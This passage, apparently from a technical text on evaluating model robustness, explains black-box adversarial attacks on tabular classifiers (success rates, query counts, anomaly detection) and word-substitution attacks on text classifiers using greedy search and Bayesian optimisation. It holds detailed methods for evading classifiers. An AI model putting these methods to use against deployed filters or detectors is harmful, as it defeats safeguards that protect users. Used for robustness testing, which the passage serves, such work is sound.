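| Intensive-care patients | 45 of 74 | 98.6–99.9% | 902–3,532 | 97.9–99.2% |
| Video quality | 9 of 23 | 65.9–82.6% | 57,600–60,200 | 50.0–67.9% |

The success rates near 100% are less impressive than they seem, because both attacks start from a row that the model already misclassifies. Without a limit on the final distance, an attack succeeds if it finds a valid starting row. The perturbations were not small on the Twitter data, where these attacks changed around 103 columns, whereas attacks that used a substitute model changed about seven.

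HopSkipJump used a mean of about 120,000 queries on the Twitter data against each of the four models, and the highest and lowest means differed by only about 120. This suggests that the count reflects the number of iterations the researchers chose rather than the difficulty of the attack.

The attacker could change only a small number of columns in the video data, which may explain the lower success rates. Some attacks on this data succeeded on almost exactly 50% of rows. The test set contained equal numbers of rows from each class, so these attacks may have worked on rows from one class but not the other.

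Itzhakev and colleagues argue that the size of a change to a table poorly predicts whether anyone would notice it, so they compared each altered row with genuine rows of the class the model assigned to it. An anomaly detector flagged all the Boundary Attack's rows on the Twitter data and at least 95% on the hospital data, but only about 20% to 30% of HopSkipJump's rows on the hospital data. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of genuine rows.

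They also handled columns that depend on one another. Body mass index follows from height and weight, so an attacker who changes a patient's weight must also update the index. When the formula was unknown, they trained a regression model to predict the dependent column from the others. The row then stays plausible only as far as the regression model is accurate.

### Swapping words

A text classifier reads a sequence of words, for instance to decide whether a film review is positive. A norm is a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter and can reverse the meaning, while replacing "film" with "movie" changes every letter and barely affects it. The budget therefore has to limit the change in meaning.

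An attacker usually lists substitutes for each word and limits how many words may change. Many attacks also use a second model to check that the altered sentence is still similar to the original. These checks can miss changes in meaning. For example, language models often place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words appear in similar contexts, so a list based on closeness alone can include opposites. A tester therefore needs people to read a sample of the altered sentences and confirm that the correct labels haven't changed.

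If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten substitutes, there are 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, possible versions of the sentence. A greedy search avoids testing most of them. It first ranks the words by removing each in turn and measuring how much the classifier's score changes, which takes 20 queries. It then tries substitutes for the highest-ranked words. Testing ten substitutes for each of three words brings the total to 50 queries. For a 200-word review, the ranking alone takes 200 queries.

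A greedy search can miss words that matter only in combination. Suppose the margin is 0.40, and changing either of two words alone lowers it only to 0.38. Changing both might make the margin negative, but the search will rank both words low and may never test changing them together.

Bayesian optimisation can learn which words matter while the attack is running. After each query it updates a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested sentences and how uncertain those predictions are. It then queries a sentence that looks promising. The model needs a measure of similarity that works for words, and one suitable choice for sentences a and b is

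$$k(a,b) = \prod_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i \neq b_i]}{\beta_i}\right)$$

The indicator is 1 if the sentences have different words at position i and 0 if the words are the same. The model learns each βᵢ from the queries. If βᵢ is 10, changing that word lowers the similarity to 0.90, so the model predicts nearly the same score. If βᵢ is 0.5, the similarity drops to 0.14. The formula does not require neighbouring words to behave alike, so the same measure would also suit categories in a table.

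Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data via Bayesian Optimization*. Fitting the statistical model becomes slow as queries accumulate, so they divided long texts into blocks and used only some of the earlier queries. Once the attack succeeded, they searched further to reduce the number of changed words. On text and protein sequences, their attack succeeded more often than earlier attacks, most of them greedy, and used fewer queries and changes.

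Comparisons like this are fair only if every attack chooses from the same substitutes. A longer or looser list of substitutes makes it easier for any search method to succeed, but some of the extra successes may be sentences whose meaning has changed.
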